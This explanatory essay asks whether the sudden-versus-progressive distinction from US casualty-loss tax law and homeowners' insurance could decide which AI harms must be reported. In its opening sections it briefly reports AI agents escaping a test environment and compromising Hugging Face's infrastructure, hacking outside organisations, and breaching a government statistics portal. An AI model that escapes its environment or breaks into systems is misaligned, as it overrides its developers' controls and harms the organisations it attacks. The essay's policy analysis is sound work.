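# Sudden and Progressive Harm in AI Incident Definitions

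## What is an incident-reporting regime, and why does the speed of harm matter?

An incident-reporting regime is a set of rules that determine which harmful or dangerous events people must or may report, who reports them, to whom, and how soon. Airlines, hospitals, nuclear plants and drug makers have long worked under such rules. The rules for artificial intelligence are recent and patchy. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both require incident reporting, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the beginning of 2027.

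Public debate about these laws has focused on fast events. In every case that Fischer and Presta (2026) describe in *AI Goes Off Script*, an AI agent, meaning a model that acts on its own through software tools, breaks into somebody else's computers. But AI can also do harm slowly. A deployed model can gradually lose accuracy, and so can the skills of the people who rely on it. Tax law and insurance handle slow harm bluntly, by excluding it. US tax law allows a deduction for a sudden casualty but not for progressive deterioration such as rust or termite damage, and insurers similarly distinguish accidents from wear. Could the same distinction decide which AI harms people have to report?

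### What the reports are for

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which explains the AI Act's reporting duty to the companies subject to it, lists two purposes first. Reports should give market surveillance authorities (the national bodies that police products on sale) early warning of harmful patterns, and the duty should make providers (the companies that put a system on the market) accountable for their systems. Shaffer Shane's *AI incident reporting*, a policy paper on the gap in British regulation, emphasizes that a regulator who collects reports learns quickly how AI is going wrong.

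Aviation is the usual model for that last purpose. The industry records its accidents and incidents in a shared database and studies them. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* reports that deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. It is hard to know how much of that fall is due to reporting, since safety systems and training improved over the same decades, partly (but surely not only) because of what investigators learned.

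*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews reporting in nine safety-critical US industries and finds that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because people who expect a fine keep quiet. The US Federal Aviation Administration addressed this problem by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run its voluntary reporting system. NASA removes the reporters' names and has received more than two million reports since 1975. The railway regulator also had NASA run a similar system, but only 23 of some 800 railway companies joined, so a good design is evidently not enough. On accountability, Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study of laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because firms became more careful. That effect, if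 real, does not depend on anyone learning from the reports.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system leads to harm. A hazard is an event or condition that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet done so. Hazards include near misses. For example, a model recommends ten times the right dose of a drug, and a nurse notices the error before giving it.

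The meanings of "incident" and "hazard" vary, which can confuse readers who move between fields. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents and reserve "hazard" for a flaw in the system itself. The AI Incident Database explains that in aviation, a small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an "incident", and it becomes an "accident" if it burns someone. An aviation incident is therefore roughly equivalent to a hazard in AI policy.

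Regulators who wait for injuries miss most of the evidence, because events that hurt nobody far outnumber harmful ones. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events.

A near miss still happens on a particular day, as when the nurse caught the dose, but a hazard that consists of a condition has no single date. For example, a corroded pipe is a hazard on every day that it still holds water.

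### The parts of a regime

A reporting duty needs a definition of what counts, a threshold of severity, a person who must report, a recipient, and a deadline. (Wei and Heim's framework has seven dimensions, including some that have less to do with speed, such as the reporter's anonymity.) The European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), part of the AI Act, contains all five parts. The provider of a high-risk AI system must report any "serious incident", the Act's term for an incident or malfunction that leads to one of four listed grave harms, to the market surveillance authority of the member state where it occurred. The report is due as soon as the provider has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer (the organisation using the system)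 "becomes aware" of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that a 2026 amending law moved the application date of the main high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for one large group of systems. The reporting article is in a different chapter from those obligations.

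In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the attack under a separate article of the EU AI Act, which covers the most powerful general-purpose models. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition arguably does not cover the attack, because it led to none of the listed harms. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argue that OpenAI did have to report it, but that future incidents may escape the requirement. OpenAI did tell the EU's AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU is also looking into Anthropic, over agents that hacked outside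 organisations. The law can still be hard to apply to a sudden event like this attack, but no one has to argue about whether or when it happened.

The definition of an incident is harder to apply to a process, such as a hospital model that misses one more tumour each month than it did the month before. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) lists as unsolved when a single AI incident begins and ends, and whether repeats of one failure count once or many times. After two years, the hospital could have one two-year incident, twenty-four monthly incidents, or one for each patient whose tumour the model missed. The Hugging Face attack can be reported without first making that choice.

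The seriousness threshold causes a worse problem. If the model misses one more tumour each month than the month before, the extra misses over the first year come to 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78, so whether the harm is serious depends on the period over which someone adds it up. A single missed tumour may be grave enough to cross the threshold, but the model missed some tumours even at its most accurate, and a doctor looking at one patient's scan cannot tell whether the miss comes from the decline or from the error rate the hospital accepted when it bought the system. The excess is visible only in the totals, while the duty to report applies only once there is a likely causal link between the system and a particular harm. Some researchers whom Sidhu and colleagues cite would have companies report all incidents, because harms that look trivial one by one can be severe in aggregate, though this would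 mean more work for whoever has to read the reports.

When rules are unclear about what must be reported, companies may not report it. Wei and Heim describe how US carmakers, under unclear rules on which safety documents they owed the road safety regulator, denied that defects existed or were related to safety. One carmaker later voluntarily recalled cars for the same problems the regulator had identified. Wei and Heim also describe how some states exempted encrypted data from breach reporting, and companies then didn't report breaches even when the thief had taken the encryption key too. A company dealing with a slow harm has at least as much room to argue that it doesn't have to report it.

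The speed of harm affects who can report it. After a break-in, the firm whose agent did it or the firm that suffered it will usually know. Evidence of a slow harm is scattered. The provider has the software logs, the hospital has the later diagnoses, and the patient has neither. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the production incidents. They add that where effects are diffuse, the provider and deployer may have no way of detecting the incident. In such cases, someone who was harmed has to report it. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, allows for this by including citizen reporting, open to the public, journalists and watchdog groups, alongside mandatory and voluntary channels. Tracking diffuse harm can require many sources.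 Harm from farm pesticides is so spread out that the US system draws on farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, medical laboratories and most state governments, among others.

Under Article 73, the report goes to the country where the incident occurred. This is simple when the incident happens in one place, such as a break-in at one hospital. But if a model gets slightly worse in hospitals across nine countries, there may be too little harm in any one country for the national authority to notice. Central collection would help, and the EU has moved partly towards it. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office will receive serious incident reports for some systems.

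The last element is the reporting clock, which starts with awareness and so can apply to harm that took years as well as harm that took a second. But the date of awareness can be hard to fix when harm is gradual. Suppose a quality officer sees a small dip in March and a slightly larger one in April, writes to the provider in May, and gets confirmation in August. A lawyer could argue that awareness began at any of these points. By contrast, Fischer and Presta complain that OpenAI waited a month after discovering that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal before it told the government. They can measure that delay because the discovery has a specific date.

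Ordinary monitoring practice may make the day even harder to pinpoint. Sidhu and colleagues advise firms to recalibrate their alert triggers and statistical baselines regularly, for example monthly or quarterly, which is sensible for reducing false alarms. But if each new baseline starts from the latest figures, a decline of one patient a month will look normal for as long as it lasts.

### Four dates for one pipe

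The date someone becomes aware of an incident is only one of the dates that matter. Suppose the protective lining of a steel water pipe inside a kitchen wall cracks in April 2016, and water reaches the bare metal. By the summer, rust has begun to thin the pipe, but the taps work normally for more than nine years. On the night of 9 January 2026, the pipe bursts and floods the floor. The owners are away and discover the flood when they return on 16 January.

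| Point in time | The pipe |
|---|---|
| The cause begins | April 2016, when the lining cracks |
| Damage begins | Summer 2016, when the metal starts to thin |
| Damage shows | 9 January 2026, when the pipe bursts |
| Someone discovers it | 16 January 2026, when the owners return |

When lightning sets fire to a roof, the first three of these happen within moments of each other, so people rarely separate them. With the pipe, they are almost ten years apart, and whether the harm was sudden depends on whether one looks at the burst, which took a second, or the rusting, which took most of a decade. It also depends on what one counts as damaged, since the damage to the pipe began in 2016 but the floor was undamaged until the night of the burst.

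The dates also don't have to come in this order. A plumber with an ultrasonic gauge could have found the thin metal in 2021, years before anything showed. Early warning, as the European Commission intends it, mostly means making the date of discovery earlier.

Existing report forms do not distinguish between the four dates. The Commission's form has fields for a start date, a date of detection and an end date, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that it defines none of them. The end date could be the day engineers fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. For the pipe, the start date could be any of the first three dates in the table. The template that Sidhu and colleagues propose instead has a field for when the incident "first occurred" and lets the reporter mark the date as known, estimated or unknown. Reporters can then be more honest about the date, but they could still correctly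 enter either April 2016 or January 2026. Sidhu and colleagues also expect harms without a clear onset to take longer to detect, and they want firms to record whatever indicators they have and note that the timing is imprecise.

### The proposal, and three cases

The simplest version of the proposal requires reports of sudden harm and excludes progressive harm. Most of the information required on the form is available as soon as a sudden event happens, and a regulator who accepts only sudden events will receive fewer reports and spend less time arguing over what they cover. But before applying the rule, someone has to decide which two of the four dates to measure between, and that decision determines whether the pipe case counts as sudden.

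Three cases from medicine test the rule in different places.

A hospital uses a diagnostic model that gets slightly worse every month. No single month's decline looks alarming, and nobody can identify the scan where the problem began.

In a second hospital, doctors who have used an AI tool for some time find less disease when it is off than they did before they had it. Their own ability to find disease has declined, although the tool works as well as it ever did.

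In a third case, the tool fails one morning, and a doctor who can no longer manage without it misses something they would once have caught. The patient is harmed that day, after the doctor's skills had declined for years.

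## How does tax law separate a sudden casualty from progressive deterioration?

Section 165(c)(3) of the federal Internal Revenue Code lets individuals deduct a loss of property outside their business if it arises from "fire, storm, shipwreck, or other casualty, or from theft". Fire is on the list, but an owner whose boiler bursts has to argue that this was an "other casualty", a term that Congress never defined. The phrase dates from 1916, and according to *Rev. Rul. 72-592* (1972), a published IRS ruling, the legislative history doesn't explain it either. Courts therefore applied a general rule for reading lists, under which a catch-all at the end covers only things of the same kind as the items before it. Fires, storms and shipwrecks have several things in common, and the courts chose suddenness as the feature that an "other casualty" must share.

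### The steadily operating cause

Three appeals decisions established what the phrase excludes. In *Matheson v. Commissioner*, the builders of a house on piles could not get long enough steel bars locally, so they overlapped shorter ones. This left only a thin shell of concrete over the steel in the middle of each beam. Salt moisture got in and rusted the reinforcing steel throughout the structure. In 1931 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, refused the owners a deduction. It required a "sudden, unexpected, or unusual cause", because damage without one would be hard to tell apart from ordinary wear and tear, which people cannot deduct on their homes. The judges also noted that nobody had established when any serious injury to the foundation occurred. Despite the bad construction, they would have been willing to call the loss a casualty if an unusual storm had knocked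 the house down.

The other two decisions, both from 1941, concerned termites. The Eighth Circuit's *Rosenberg v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1952) gives the facts of each. In *United States v. Rogers*, the owners bought a house in 1920 and discovered in 1929 that termites or dry rot had damaged it so badly that an architect advised razing it. In *Fay v. Helvering*, the owners of a house from 1913 found in 1935 that termites had weakened the columns and beams holding up two porch roofs. Both sets of owners lost. The Second Circuit's opinion in *Fay* defines a casualty, in wording that later courts repeat, as an accident or "some sudden invasion by a hostile agency", which excludes "the progressive deterioration of property through a steadily operating cause". The court held that the Fay family's loss was gradual even though they learned of the damage all at once.

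### The elements of a casualty

In its 1972 ruling, the IRS said the loss must come from an event that is (1) identifiable, (2) damaging to property, and (3) sudden, unexpected and unusual. A sudden event is "swift and precipitous and not gradual or progressive". An unexpected event is one that people don't ordinarily anticipate and that the owner did not intend. An unusual event does not commonly happen in daily life or in the activity the owner was engaged in at the time.

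The IRS wrote the ruling because of White v. Commissioner (1967), in which a man accidentally slammed a car door on his wife's hand. The blow broke two flanges of the setting of her engagement ring, and when she shook her hand the diamond dropped or flew out. They never found it. The slam was identifiable, sudden, unintended and unusual. But the IRS had until then required the complete or partial destruction of property, and the diamond was presumably intact. The Tax Court, which hears disputes between taxpayers and the IRS, held that a stone lost beyond recovery had no value to its owner, and the IRS accepted this. If the setting had instead worn thin over twenty years and the stone had slipped out unnoticed, the couple would have lost just as much money, but they could not have identified a sudden event that caused the loss.

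In practice, a loss has to be sudden, unexpected and unusual to count as a casualty. The ruling joins the three adjectives with "and", but Matheson and the IRS's current guide for taxpayers, *Publication 547*, use "or". Read literally, "or" would let a slow loss qualify if it was unusual enough. In the same guide, however, the IRS refuses a deduction for an antique rug ruined by a new puppy because the damage wasn't unexpected and unusual, without considering whether it was sudden. In *Rev. Rul. 87-59* (1987), a timber company's loss after a beetle attack was both unexpected and unusual, but the IRS held that it was not a casualty because the timber took nine months to rot.

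### How fast is sudden?

Martin Rosenberg bought a house near St. Louis in April 1946, after an architect had tested the joists and found them sound. Termites were discovered in April 1947. They had entered through a small crack in the foundation and damaged 10 or 12 feet of one joist and parts of a window frame. Rosenberg claimed a deduction of $1,800.74 for repairing and treating the building. The Tax Court refused it, but the Eighth Circuit reversed that decision.

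The Eighth Circuit wrote that "suddenness is a comparative term" and that the right comparison was with normal depreciation. A well-kept house in that climate would last 25 to 50 years or more, so termites that destroyed its timbers in a month, three months or even a year would be acting suddenly. The court did not reject Rogers or Fay. It thought those owners had failed to show that their termites were fast, whereas Rosenberg could show it because the inspection and the discovery were only a year apart. Without the architect's visit, he would have had no way to prove that the damage was recent.

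Judge Johnsen dissented. He read the statute as covering kinds of force, however long they operate, so termite damage either always counts as a casualty or never does. Termites eat timber in the same way throughout an infestation, and finding them early only means that they have eaten less. He added that the majority's reasoning would apply equally well to dry rot.

Twelve years later, the U.S. Tax Court heard a dry rot case, *Hoppe v. Commissioner* (1964). The judge described a "fast termite" exception that had grown out of Rosenberg and that the Tax Court had applied to a period of about 8 months. The Hoppes had found dry rot in November 1959 and blamed the heavy rains of early 1958, which would make the damage 18 to 22 months old. The judge doubted that the exception could stretch that far without becoming absurd, but he didn't have to decide, because the Hoppes could not prove when the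 rot began. Their 1956 inspection report covered only the substructure, and the rot was in the walls above it, so the rains might only have worsened rot that had already started.

In *Rev. Rul. 59-277* (1959), the IRS agreed to follow the fast-termite decisions where the facts were substantially the same. It withdrew that concession in *Rev. Rul. 63-232* (1963) after consulting the scientific literature. Leading authorities believed that termites do little or no structural damage in their first two years, and that under normal conditions a house needs extensive repairs only after three to eight years. On this evidence, no termite damage could be as sudden as a fire. The IRS also adopted, nearly word for word, Johnsen's argument that the time of discovery may affect how much damage there is but does not change the nature of the event.

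The entomological evidence is less decisive than the IRS suggested. Rosenberg's damage was slight, as the experts would have predicted, but still expensive to repair. The evidence does undermine the Eighth Circuit's picture of termites destroying a building's timbers within months. The IRS's ruling did not bind the courts, and Tax Court judges went on citing the exception, but the IRS still lists termite damage as a loss that people cannot deduct.

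### Beetles and fungus

The IRS at first ruled out whole classes of cause for the loss of trees, as Johnsen would have done for termites. *Rev. Rul. 57-599* (1957) dealt with nine elms. Five died of the disease phloem necrosis, within days of their bark splitting open. Insects attacked the other four, which were healthy on 1 July and dead by 10 July. The IRS refused a deduction for all nine. It said that the insects might have arrived suddenly, but the trees had died by progressive deterioration.

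In 1979 the IRS relaxed its position on rapid insect damage. According to its later summary, the new ruling allowed a deduction for ornamental pines that died within 5 to 10 days of a massive and unexpected attack by southern pine beetles. Disease remained excluded from the deduction. In *Coleman v. Commissioner*, which the U.S. Tax Court decided in 1981, a Michigan homeowner had lost a 60-foot elm to Dutch elm disease. His gardener sprayed the tree on 16 June 1977 and saw nothing wrong with it, but on 5 July city inspectors found the leaves wilting over two-thirds of the crown.

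Arthur Coleman argued that his elm had suffered a sudden attack of insects, because beetles usually carry the Dutch elm disease fungus from tree to tree. The U.S. Tax Court found no evidence of an attack, since nobody had found any beetle holes and the neighbour's elm was healthy even though its branches mingled with those of Coleman's. The court also held that disease is never a casualty, whether it kills quickly or slowly. One reason was that a flat rule is workable and saves courts from having to sort fast diseases from slow ones. The loss was also not very unusual, since the city had lost about 4,440 of its roughly 8,000 privately owned elms to the disease since 1952.

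A companion case, Maher v. Commissioner, concerned which dates to use in judging whether a loss was sudden. Insects had infected ornamental palms with lethal yellowing, which kills a palm in 9 to 10 months on average. The owner relied on the moment of infection, because nothing could save the trees after that. The court held that the loss itself must be sudden, not just its onset. Earlier judges had been more generous. In one case that the Eighth Circuit cited in Rosenberg, a hurricane washed the sand away from a house's foundation posts. The posts sank gradually over two years, but the Tax Court still allowed the deduction.

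| Damage | Time it took | Casualty? |
|---|---|---|
| Pines killed by beetles (1979 ruling) | 5 to 10 days | Yes |
| Elm killed by fungus (Coleman) | Unknown; most of the crown wilted within three weeks | No |
| Palms killed by disease (Maher) | 9 to 10 months on average | No |
| Joist and window eaten by termites (Rosenberg) | 12 months at most | Yes |
| Posts sinking after a hurricane | 2 years | Yes |

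The speed of the damage does not consistently explain these outcomes, because elapsed time decided only the beetle, palm and termite cases. Even in those cases, the courts never set a maximum time. The courts decided the hurricane case as they did because the cause was dramatic, and the elm case because the cause was a disease.

### Walls, wells and water heaters

When something decays for years and then breaks suddenly, courts generally base their decision on the decay. The Journal of Accountancy's *When is a casualty “sudden, unexpected, or unusual”?* (2013) cites Carlson, a 1981 case about a collapsed well. The Tax Court refused a casualty deduction because the well's timber sidewalls had been deteriorating, regardless of how abruptly the well collapsed.

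The fullest treatment is the U.S. Tax Court's *Alphonso v. Comm'r* (2016). On 12 May 2005, part of a roughly 65-foot stone retaining wall below an apartment complex in upper Manhattan fell onto the road beneath it. The co-operative that owned the complex charged its members for the repairs. Christina Alphonso's share was $26,390, of which she claimed $23,188 as a casualty loss, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Damage from collapsed retaining wall is not deductible to co-op stockholder* (2016). The Tax Court first decided against her, ruling that she had no property interest in the land. An appeals court disagreed and sent the case back for the Tax Court to decide whether the collapse was a casualty.

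In August 1985 an engineer reported that the wall had cracks, failing drains and damage "of serious magnitude", but a second firm found no sign of instability that autumn. In 1998 about six cubic feet of rock and mortar fell onto the pavement, and in 1999 another firm advised replacing the wall, though only as a medium priority. Alphonso's expert blamed the heavy rain of spring 2005, which he said had overloaded a drainage system that the co-operative had altered the year before. The judge rejected his evidence, partly because the expert had used a guideline for walls made of different materials.

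The IRS's expert assessed the wall by its factor of safety, the ratio of the forces holding it up to the forces pushing it over. A wall fails when this ratio falls to 1.0. Leaving groundwater out of the model, he estimated that the factor had fallen from about 1.40 when the wall was new to 1.14 by May 2005. With groundwater included, it was already at about 1.0 or below. Extra water from the altered drains could have cut the factor by around 4%, which he considered insignificant. A cut of that size would bring down a wall at 1.04 but would only lower a new wall from 1.40 to 1.34. The U.S. Tax Court accordingly found that the rain and the drains may have influenced when the wall fell, but that the cause was deterioration that had begun at least 20 years earlier. The expert also testified that without repairs the wall would have come down anyway, which makes the court's answer more convincing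 even if the rain was the final trigger.

A preventable collapse can still qualify as a casualty if it did not result from long decay. In Heyn (1966), also described in the Journal of Accountancy, a contractor ignored the soil engineers' advice while digging into a steep hillside, and a landslide followed. The Tax Court ruled the landslide a casualty because a large mass of earth had moved suddenly and violently, even though someone might have foreseen or prevented it.

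The rule changes again when the item that breaks damages other property. If a rusty water heater bursts, the IRS refuses a deduction for the heater but counts the rust and water damage to the rugs and drapes as a casualty. The Tax Court made the same distinction in Cooper (2003), where an old washing-machine hose that had gradually deteriorated split and flooded a home. The court allowed a casualty loss for the belongings that the water ruined. For the kitchen pipe that rusted for more than nine years before it burst, this approach would count the damage to the floor as a casualty but not the loss of the pipe.

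This is hard to reconcile fully with Alphonso. The heater rusted as gradually as the wall decayed, yet the burst counts as a sudden event for the owner of the rugs. Applying the test to each piece of property separately would reconcile the two. The wall itself had decayed, like the heater, while the rugs were in good condition until the water reached them. On that reading, the owner of a car parked under the wall would have had a casualty on 12 May 2005, even though Alphonso did not.

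### Exceptions for slow damage to many homes

The IRS has twice let homeowners treat plainly gradual damage as a casualty. It used safe harbours, under which it promises not to challenge taxpayers who follow a set procedure. The first, *Rev. Proc. 2010-36* (2010), covers imported drywall that builders installed from 2001 onwards. Homeowners noticed sulphurous smells and blackened copper wiring, and a federal study of 51 homes then found a strong association between the drywall, hydrogen sulphide in the air and corroding metal. The second, *Rev. Proc. 2017-60* (2017), covers concrete foundations, mainly in Connecticut, that contain the mineral pyrrhotite. Pyrrhotite reacts with water and oxygen to form products that expand and crack the concrete.

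In both documents the IRS restates that progressive deterioration is not a casualty, then makes an exception for "unique circumstances". Because no sudden event establishes the cause, year and amount of the loss, the IRS provides other ways to determine them. The owner identifies a damaging material, through an official two-step method for drywall or a licensed engineer's written evaluation for concrete. The loss is assigned to the year in which the owner pays for repairs, and its amount is based on the repair bill rather than the fall in the home's value. An owner who is still seeking money from an insurer or through a court can claim only 75% of the unreimbursed cost for the time being. Owners who do not use these rules have to prove a sudden event in the ordinary way.

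Thousands of elm owners received no such help, so the number of victims alone can't explain the difference. The drywall and concrete were defective products that investigators could test for, which probably made an exception easier to limit.

### The deduction today

Most of the homeowners in these cases could not claim now, however quickly the damage happened. Since 2018, individuals have been able to deduct casualty losses on personal property only if a federally declared disaster caused them. The exception is for people who also have casualty gains, for example because an insurer paid more for a wrecked camper than it had cost them. They can deduct other casualty losses from those gains. The drywall procedure now applies only within this exception. For foundations, the IRS let owners count some later repairs as 2017 losses. A 2025 act made the restriction permanent but also allowed deductions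 for state-declared disasters from 2026, according to the University of Illinois Tax School's *One Big Beautiful Bill Implements Significant Tax Package*. The state's governor and the US Treasury Secretary must agree that the damage is severe enough, according to Wheeler CPA's *More Taxpayers May Qualify for the Casualty Loss Deduction*.

The taxpayer also can't deduct the full loss. The ordinary rule subtracts $100 per casualty and then 10% of adjusted gross income for the year. Someone with an adjusted gross income of $80,000 and an uninsured loss of $20,000 can deduct 20,000 − 100 − 8,000 = $11,900. For certain major disasters the only subtraction is $500, which would leave $19,500. In August 2026 Congress passed a bill to extend these easier terms to more recent disasters. WICPA's *AICPA supports disaster tax bill, presses for permanent relief* (2026) reported late that month that the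 bill was awaiting the president's signature.

### What suddenness does for the tax system

People pay income tax year by year, so a deduction must have a year and an amount. A sudden event usually provides both. The loss normally belongs to the year of the event. For a damaged home, the amount is the smaller of the owner's adjusted basis (roughly the purchase price plus improvements) and the fall in market value from just before the event to just after it, minus any insurance payment. Suppose a house with a basis of $250,000 is worth $300,000 just before a fire and $220,000 just after. The loss is $80,000 before insurance. If rot does the same $80,000 of damage over sixteen years, the loss averages $5,000 a year, but nobody has appraised the house each year, so it is hard to separate any one year's damage from changes in house prices.

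Tax law can assign a loss to a particular year without a sudden event, though. The statute lists theft in the same sentence as fire and shipwreck, and the IRS's *Topic no. 515, Casualty, disaster, and theft losses* says that victims generally deduct a theft in the year they discover it, even if an employee has been embezzling for a decade by then. The safe harbours assign the loss to the year of payment. Even the loss from a sudden casualty can fall in a later year. In one IRS example, a tree falls on a house in December 2023, the insurer declines part of the claim in January 2025, and the unpaid part counts as a 2025 loss.

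The better argument for the suddenness test, made in Matheson, is that it excludes the ordinary cost of owning property. Every roof wears out, and if owners could deduct the wear, other taxpayers would help pay for the upkeep of every home in the country. But suddenness is only a rough way of excluding such costs, because the test also excludes some unusual losses. Foundations do not ordinarily crumble because of a mineral in the concrete, yet the IRS needed a special procedure to make those losses deductible.

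Tax law treats businesses differently because wear on their property is a cost of earning income, which they can deduct over time as depreciation. They can also deduct an unusual loss without showing a casualty. The timber company whose pines rotted over nine months deducted them as an ordinary business loss instead. It had to show that the loss was complete and that identifiable events fixed it in a particular year. The company had bulldozed the worthless trees into piles and burned them, and the IRS accepted this as evidence.

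## How do insurers treat loss that builds up slowly?

Homeowners' insurance excludes wear because upkeep is an ordinary cost of owning a house, which is much the same reason the court in Matheson refused the deduction. A common US contract is ISO's *Homeowners 3 Special Form* (2011), which was updated in 2022. (ISO, the Insurance Services Office, drafts standard wording that insurers adopt or adapt.) The form covers any direct physical loss to the building unless an exclusion applies. The exclusions include "wear and tear, marring, deterioration", rust and other corrosion, dry rot, settling, and damage by insects or rodents. An insurer using this form would have refused a claim for Rosenberg's termite damage, however quickly it occurred.

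### Why insurers leave out wear

PropertyCasualty360's *Damage to Roof* (2008), an advice column in the insurance trade press, calls wear uninsurable because it will happen over time. Suppose a roof costs $15,000 and lasts 25 years. Every owner will need a new one, so the insurer would have to charge each of them $600 a year plus its expenses. The owners would do better to save the money themselves. But if one house in a thousand burns down each year, at a cost of $300,000, each owner can pay about $300 a year to be covered for a loss that few could afford.

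Another reason is moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when somebody else will pay. The owner decides when to paint the siding and whether to clear the gutters. The form sometimes requires care where it makes a difference. For example, it covers damage from frozen pipes only if the owner drained the system or took reasonable care to keep the house heated.

Neither reason applies well to slow damage that nobody could see. The form excludes mould and wet rot unless they are hidden inside a wall or under a floor and result from an accidental plumbing leak. PropertyCasualty360's *Homeowners HO 00 03 03 22 Revisions* (2022) explains that owners should deal with mould they can see but can't be expected to know about mould behind a wall. The insurer pays even if the hidden leak has gone on for a long time. But many insurers use their own stricter wording, which excludes water that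 seeps continuously over weeks, months or years.

The time between a cause and its visible effect doesn't matter much either. An Indiana reader told PropertyCasualty360 that an insurer had refused a claim because too much time had passed between a hailstorm and the wet patches indoors. PropertyCasualty360 replied that the form sets no such time limit, since people rarely know about a loss until they see signs of it. According to its *Ice and Snow Damage and the Exclusion for Faulty Workmanship* (2009), an insurer also can't refuse to pay for snow damage because the roof was already worn. Tax law treated Alphonso's wall less generously, although the evidence that rain had brought it down was also weaker.

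Insurers and tax courts both interpret an item on a list by the items around it. The homeowners' form excludes damage by the owner's animals, but the neighbouring exclusions are mostly things that happen as a house ages. In PropertyCasualty360's view, scratches on a door therefore count as wear, while an owner whose dog bites through tubes of paint and spatters the walls has a case for coverage. The IRS, however, decided against the owner of the antique rug and the puppy.

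### What the decay goes on to cause

An ensuing-loss clause restores cover for a further loss that results from an excluded cause, unless another part of the policy excludes that loss. If mice gnaw through wires in a wall and start a fire, the insurer pays for the fire damage but not for the gnawed wires.

The form has a more specific provision for plumbing. When the rusted kitchen pipe bursts, the insurer pays for the ruined floor and for opening and repairing the wall to reach the pipe, but not for the pipe itself. The IRS similarly distinguishes between a burst water heater and the rugs it damages.

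The clause is less helpful when covered and excluded causes together produce the same damage. Many US courts then look for the efficient proximate cause, the one that predominated or set the others in motion, and decide the whole claim by whether the policy covers it. In Sabella v. Wisler, a California case from 1963, a badly installed sewer pipe broke and leaked into the loose fill under a house, and the house sank. The policy excluded settling, but the state's supreme court made the insurer pay because the broken pipe had caused the settling. If the ground had already been sinking and the pipe had only hastened it, the same rule would probably have favoured the insurer.

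Insurers have tried to avoid this inquiry for some of the largest risks. ISO's form excludes losses from floods and earth movement even when another cause contributes "concurrently or in any sequence". Some states enforce such wording, but others, including California and Washington, do not let it override the efficient-cause rule. ISO did not attach the wording to its exclusion for wear and tear, so a small contribution from rust does not defeat a claim the way a small contribution from floodwater can.

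### When is a crumbling house a collapse?

The Connecticut foundations that the IRS made an exception for also led to insurance claims, and the owners' chances of being paid depended heavily on how their policies defined "collapse". Traub Lieberman's *Connecticut Answers Critical Questions Regarding Scope of Collapse Coverage in Homeowners Policies* (2019) puts the number of homes built with defective concrete at 30,000 or more. The concrete cracks over many years, and most of the houses are still standing.

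Older policies often covered collapse without defining it. In Beach, the Connecticut Supreme Court held that an undefined "collapse" includes a substantial impairment of a building's structural integrity, so the building need not have fallen. The court narrowed this in Karas in November 2019, holding that the building must also be in imminent danger of falling down, as PropertyCasualty360's *Concrete cases crumble in Connecticut* (2019) reports. The judges reasoned that otherwise the policy's exclusion for settling and cracking would have no effect. The policy in Karas also excluded damage to the foundation. Carlton Fields' *Connecticut Supreme Court Fortifies Crumbling Foundation Claim Denials* notes the court's view that people ordinarily think of basement walls as part of the foundation.

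Other insurers had already changed their wording. Hartford did not clearly define "collapse" until 2005, when it began to require "an abrupt falling down or caving in" that leaves the building unfit to occupy. In Jemiola, decided the same day as Karas, the court found this definition unambiguous and ruled for Hartford (Simpson Thacher, *Connecticut Supreme Court Rules That Crumbling Foundation Claims Are Not Covered*, 2019). A homeowner with a Hartford policy would therefore have wanted to show that the walls were badly impaired before 2005, which is difficult when the damage is a crack that widens a little every winter.

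| Policy wording | What the owner has to show |
|---|---|
| "Collapse", undefined, under Beach | Substantial impairment of the structure |
| "Collapse", undefined, after Karas | Substantial impairment and imminent danger of falling down |
| "Abrupt falling down or caving in" (Jemiola) | The building, or part of it, has actually fallen and cannot be used |

The concrete has the same chemistry in every row. A federal district judge in Connecticut sorted a large group of claims this way, dismissing those of owners who relied entirely on unambiguous wording and leaving the others to wait for the state supreme court. The strictest wording is also awkward because an owner who props up a failing wall before it falls cannot claim for collapse.

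### From accidents to occurrences

Liability insurance pays for harm that the policyholder does to others, and insurers deliberately extended it to slow harm. Until 1966, the standard US business policy covered injuries "caused by accident", which led to disputes over whether a disease or a long leak could be an accident. The 1966 form instead covered an "occurrence", defined to include "continuous or repeated exposure to conditions", as long as the policyholder neither expected nor intended the resulting injury. Harm no longer had to be sudden, but it still had to be unexpected, whereas the tax cases usually require both.

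This raised the problem of dates again, because businesses change insurers and a policy normally covers only injury that happens while it is in force. Asbestos made the problem expensive. A worker can inhale the fibres for years and not fall ill until decades later. US courts developed several rules, called triggers, to decide which policies had to respond:

- Under an exposure trigger, the policies in force while the worker was breathing in the fibres respond. A federal appeals court adopted this rule in 1980 in the Forty-Eight Insulations case, partly because fibres start to injure the lungs soon after a worker inhales them.
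- Under a manifestation trigger, the policy in force when the disease becomes apparent responds. Another appeals court chose this rule in Eagle-Picher in 1982.
- Under a continuous trigger, every policy from first exposure to manifestation responds, on the theory that the injury continues throughout. The leading case is Keene, from 1981.

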